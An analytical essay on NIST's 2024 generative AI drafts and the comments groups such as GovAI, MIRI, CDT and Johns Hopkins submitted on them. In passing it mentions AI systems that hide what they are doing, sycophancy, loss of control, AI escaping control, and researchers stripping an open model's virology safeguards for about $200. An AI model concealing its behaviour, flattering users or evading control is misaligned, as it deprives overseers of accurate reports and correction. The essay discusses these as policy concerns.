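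SiliconANGLE included a comment from Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who said the success of NIST's ideas would depend partly on whether industry adopted them. The pilot later drew few participants, which supported his point.

TechCrunch and SiliconANGLE repeated a claim by Clarity, a deepfake detection company, that the number of deepfakes had risen by 900% in a year. Neither explained how Clarity had counted them. TechCrunch described the source as "data", and SiliconANGLE's article that evening described it as a "recent study". The figure may be right, but a vendor's unexplained count is poor evidence of how fast the problem was growing.

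The most substantial assessment in the first week came from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Miller interviewed for Tech Policy Press. Toner called NIST "notoriously underfunded, understaffed", mentioned reports that its buildings were crumbling, and described the work as "really quite heroic" in the circumstances. Miller included a six-month deadline among those circumstances, but the order had set no such deadline for the drafts.

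Toner gave the drafts measured praise, saying they were "laying more bricks in the wall" by giving people shared concepts to work with, not trying to solve the problems. Toner liked the synthetic content paper as a compendium of methods with their strengths and weaknesses. Toner found the standards plan useful because people had called for American leadership on AI standards for years without making clear what they wanted to standardize, and NIST had now listed topics and sorted them by readiness.

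### Who commented

NIST lists more than 80 submissions on AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile. The commenters included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as bankers, music publishers, a hospital group and a coalition of 14 state attorneys general. Many AI safety organizations also commented, including Apollo Research, METR, FAR AI, Conjecture and the Future of Life Institute. NIST lists nearly 50 submissions on AI 100-4, the synthetic content paper, several of them from companies with a stake in provenance technology, such as Adobe, Truepic and Digimarc. It lists at least 38 on AI 100-5, the standards plan, including submissions from Mastercard, Hitachi and Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives.

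Few commenters seem to have discussed NIST GenAI. It does not appear in the submissions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Public Knowledge, the Future of Privacy Forum or Partnership on AI, or in the one by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Partnership on AI urged NIST to coordinate its synthetic content research with ARIA, a testing program NIST had launched five days before comments closed. NIST therefore received a great deal of advice on its documents but very little on the design of its contest, including the scoring, which an outside reader might have questioned.

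### Comments on the Generative AI Profile

Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, sent one of the most detailed submissions, writing for themselves. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett et al., 2024), they mainly wanted the draft profile to be easier to act on. They asked NIST to group the 12 risks by stage of an AI system's life, by input (data, algorithms or computing power), or by who causes the harm. They also asked NIST to mark individual actions as "core" or "non-core". The draft already had a "foundational" label, but NIST had applied it to most subcategories as a whole, so it covered hundreds of actions.

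NIST responded to the request for groups in a footnote to the final profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The footnote suggests that organizations could divide the risks into malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society. Data privacy is in all three groups, which doesn't help a company that wants to make one person responsible for each risk. NIST puts "human-AI configuration" under misuse, although much of it concerns people who trust a system too much, and Murray and colleagues had linked it to users with no bad intentions. NIST did not rank the actions by importance, but it cut their number roughly in half, which partly addressed the same problem.

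Murray and colleagues also proposed adding six risks to NIST's list: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, election interference, "collective failure" and loss of control. Collective failure occurs when many organizations rely on one model and share its flaws. If a widely used hiring model is biased against a group, members of that group may be rejected by every employer that uses it. Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully direct what AI systems do. NIST added none of the six, though the final version's introduction mentions labor markets and the danger of many decision-makers depending on the same model.

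The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, made a narrower version of the same request. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) asked for a separate category for misalignment, which it defined as a system's objectives or behavior departing from human values, intentions or expectations. The draft had mentioned misalignment under human-AI configuration. MIRI argued that it didn't belong there, because a system can pursue the wrong goal even when its users understand it, and because the remedies are different. For example, training staff to double-check a chatbot's answers does nothing about a system that hides what it is doing. For systems capable of large-scale harm, MIRI wanted developers to make an affirmative case that it was safe to continue before doing so.

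NIST adopted half of MIRI's suggestion. Its final definition of human-AI configuration covers over-reliance, emotional entanglement, treating software as a person, and irrational distrust of algorithms, which is almost exactly the list MIRI had proposed for that category. But NIST did not create the new category MIRI had proposed for misalignment, so the definitions of the 12 risks no longer mention it.

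NIST said it had limited the final version to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. That rule is reasonable for a document that hospitals and banks are supposed to use, and MIRI conceded that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous. But NIST applied the rule unevenly. Its section on weapons begins with what generative AI may do "in the future" and acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. MIRI had cited sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it expects they want to hear, and researchers had already documented it. NIST could have included misalignment on that basis and left out the more distant scenarios.

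Public Knowledge, a US group that works on copyright and internet policy, worried that intellectual property, a risk already on NIST's list, would get too much attention. Garcia (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, argued that companies will look after intellectual property without prompting because they can be sued over it and can estimate the cost. They face no such costs for misinformation. A company that is too cautious about copyright may also train its model on a narrower range of material, which can make the model more biased. Garcia asked NIST to warn against this and to confirm that a legal review of fair use (the US rule that permits some copying without permission) is an acceptable way to manage the risk. NIST's final definition of the intellectual property risk acknowledges fair use but doesn't include the warning.

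The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) recommended treating generative AI risks as extensions of the general AI risks that NIST had already described, instead of listing them separately, since many of the same precautions work for both. It also proposed adding "data degradation", the damage that synthetic content does when developers train later models on it. NIST kept its separate list and did not add the risk.

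### Comments on labeling and detection

Civil society groups broadly liked AI 100-4. Their main concern was what would happen if companies actually put its methods to use.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, observed in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) that NIST had assessed each technique separately without describing how they would work together across many platforms. A label is of little use if the next platform can't read it. CDT wanted NIST to recommend a continuing process that would bring together developers, platforms, researchers and users.

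CDT also counted eight places where NIST called for more research, and asked NIST to name the companies that should give independent researchers the necessary data. Researchers were losing access to data at the time. Meta was closing CrowdTangle, a tool they used to study how content spreads, and more than 300 AI researchers had signed a letter saying that companies had suspended accounts or threatened legal action over good-faith research. NIST can't make a company share data, so companies would have been free to ignore a recommendation.

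CDT's most concrete request was to treat child sexual abuse material separately from non-consensual intimate images. Abuse material is illegal whatever the circumstances, so the main obstacle to filtering it is that a developer who keeps examples to train a filter may be committing a crime. The difficulty with intimate images of adults is that software can't determine from a picture whether the person consented. Removing every sexual image from training data would also remove medical and educational material. CDT suggested that image generators might at least ask users whether the person depicted had agreed. It acknowledged that users could easily lie, but thought the question might deter some of them.

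The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, wrote mainly about privacy. Metadata can reveal where someone was, and Future of Privacy Forum (2024) pointed out that it is unclear how to reconcile sharing metadata with a person's right to delete data about themselves. It asked NIST to study privacy-enhancing technologies and to coordinate with agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which was writing a rule on impersonation. Garcia noted a conflict that is more difficult to resolve, which is that hiding provenance data or making it difficult to remove makes it more robust but also makes it harder for people to notice and delete information about themselves. Someone who photographs a protest, for example, may want to prove that the picture is real without revealing who took it.

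Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 100 partner organizations from industry, media and academia, asked NIST to use the terms "direct disclosure" and "indirect disclosure" consistently. A direct disclosure is one that the audience sees, such as a label. An indirect disclosure is a signal for software, such as metadata, which a platform may use to produce a label. Partnership on AI was concerned that a technical paper could lose sight of the audience. It wanted to know whether people understand content better when they learn that AI made it but not who was responsible, and how often fake labels turn up in practice. It also asked for a separate section on cryptographically signed metadata and a discussion of how people can tell that they are dealing with a real human online.

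### Dangerous models and the July draft

AI safety readers also discussed the drafts informally, and one was harsher, complaining that SP 800-218A, the secure software draft, ignored the danger of releasing a dual-use foundation model and the need to evaluate its effects before use. The same reader said AI 600-1 took chemical and biological weapons far too lightly.

Booth and colleagues left deployment out of SP 800-218A, as the critic complained, because the order had asked only for guidance on secure development. A developer could follow all their advice and still publish a dangerous model with secure code. If any of the four drafts should have addressed whether to release a model, it was AI 600-1, and the complaint is fair there. Murray and colleagues found that AI 600-1 covered model evaluations and red-teaming at length but included no actions on different ways of releasing a model,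 such as releasing it in stages.

The critic objected that NIST relied on research showing that language models were little more help than a web search in planning a biological attack. The critic argued that this research applied only to models used through a company's interface. This matters because people can often disable the safeguards on a model they have downloaded. The critic also complained that NIST said only that the risks should be "carefully monitored".

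NIST did use those words, but it asked for more than monitoring. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) cited four actions the draft recommended for keeping weapons information out of training data or checking for it there. The center still found them inadequate, for reasons that largely support the critic. Developers can't rely on controlling training data when a model is available for download, because other people can train it further. Researchers had removed one open model's safeguards against answering virology questions for about $200 in computing costs.

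The center also considered NIST's category of "CBRN information" both too broad and too narrow. The category included general facts about anthrax bacteria, which add little danger, but left out automated laboratory equipment that could make a pathogen. The center asked NIST to rename the category "CBRN capabilities" and to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, since each requires different precautions.

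NIST renamed the category "CBRN information or capabilities" and added design capabilities to the definition, but kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. It changed little in response to the critic's other points. NIST still reported that language models gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine, though it limited this finding to the best models at the time of the studies. Its discussion of those studies does not distinguish downloadable models from others. The evidence was limited. According to the Johns Hopkins center, nobody had yet tested how much help a model trained specifically on virology would provide, or a language model combined with biological design tools. NIST's wording on monitoring became, if anything, weaker. In the draft, NIST had told readers what they should do, but in the final text it wrote that "ongoing assessments of this risk would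 be enhanced by monitoring".

In July, the US AI Safety Institute issued a draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which addressed the critic's concern more fully. According to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, the draft's objectives include anticipating and measuring misuse, preventing model theft, and making sure that developers have the risks under control before deployment. Its suggested safeguards include limiting access to a model's capabilities, which is very close to what the critic had found missing from SP 800-218A. The draft was probably not a response to such complaints, because the order had already assigned NIST related work due that month.

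The July draft drew objections from opposite directions. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* asked for more specific recommendations, including on risk thresholds. TechFreedom's *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models* argued that NIST had ignored the benefits of open models and should weigh them against the additional risk. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed the draft as an important step but noted that guidance on accidents and misalignment was still to come. That omission is better evidence on the Christiano dispute than anything released in April, because three months after the appointment became an issue, the institute's draft covered people misusing AI but left out scenarios in which AI itself escapes control. The institute revised the draft and took comments on NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing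 Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* until 15 March 2025.
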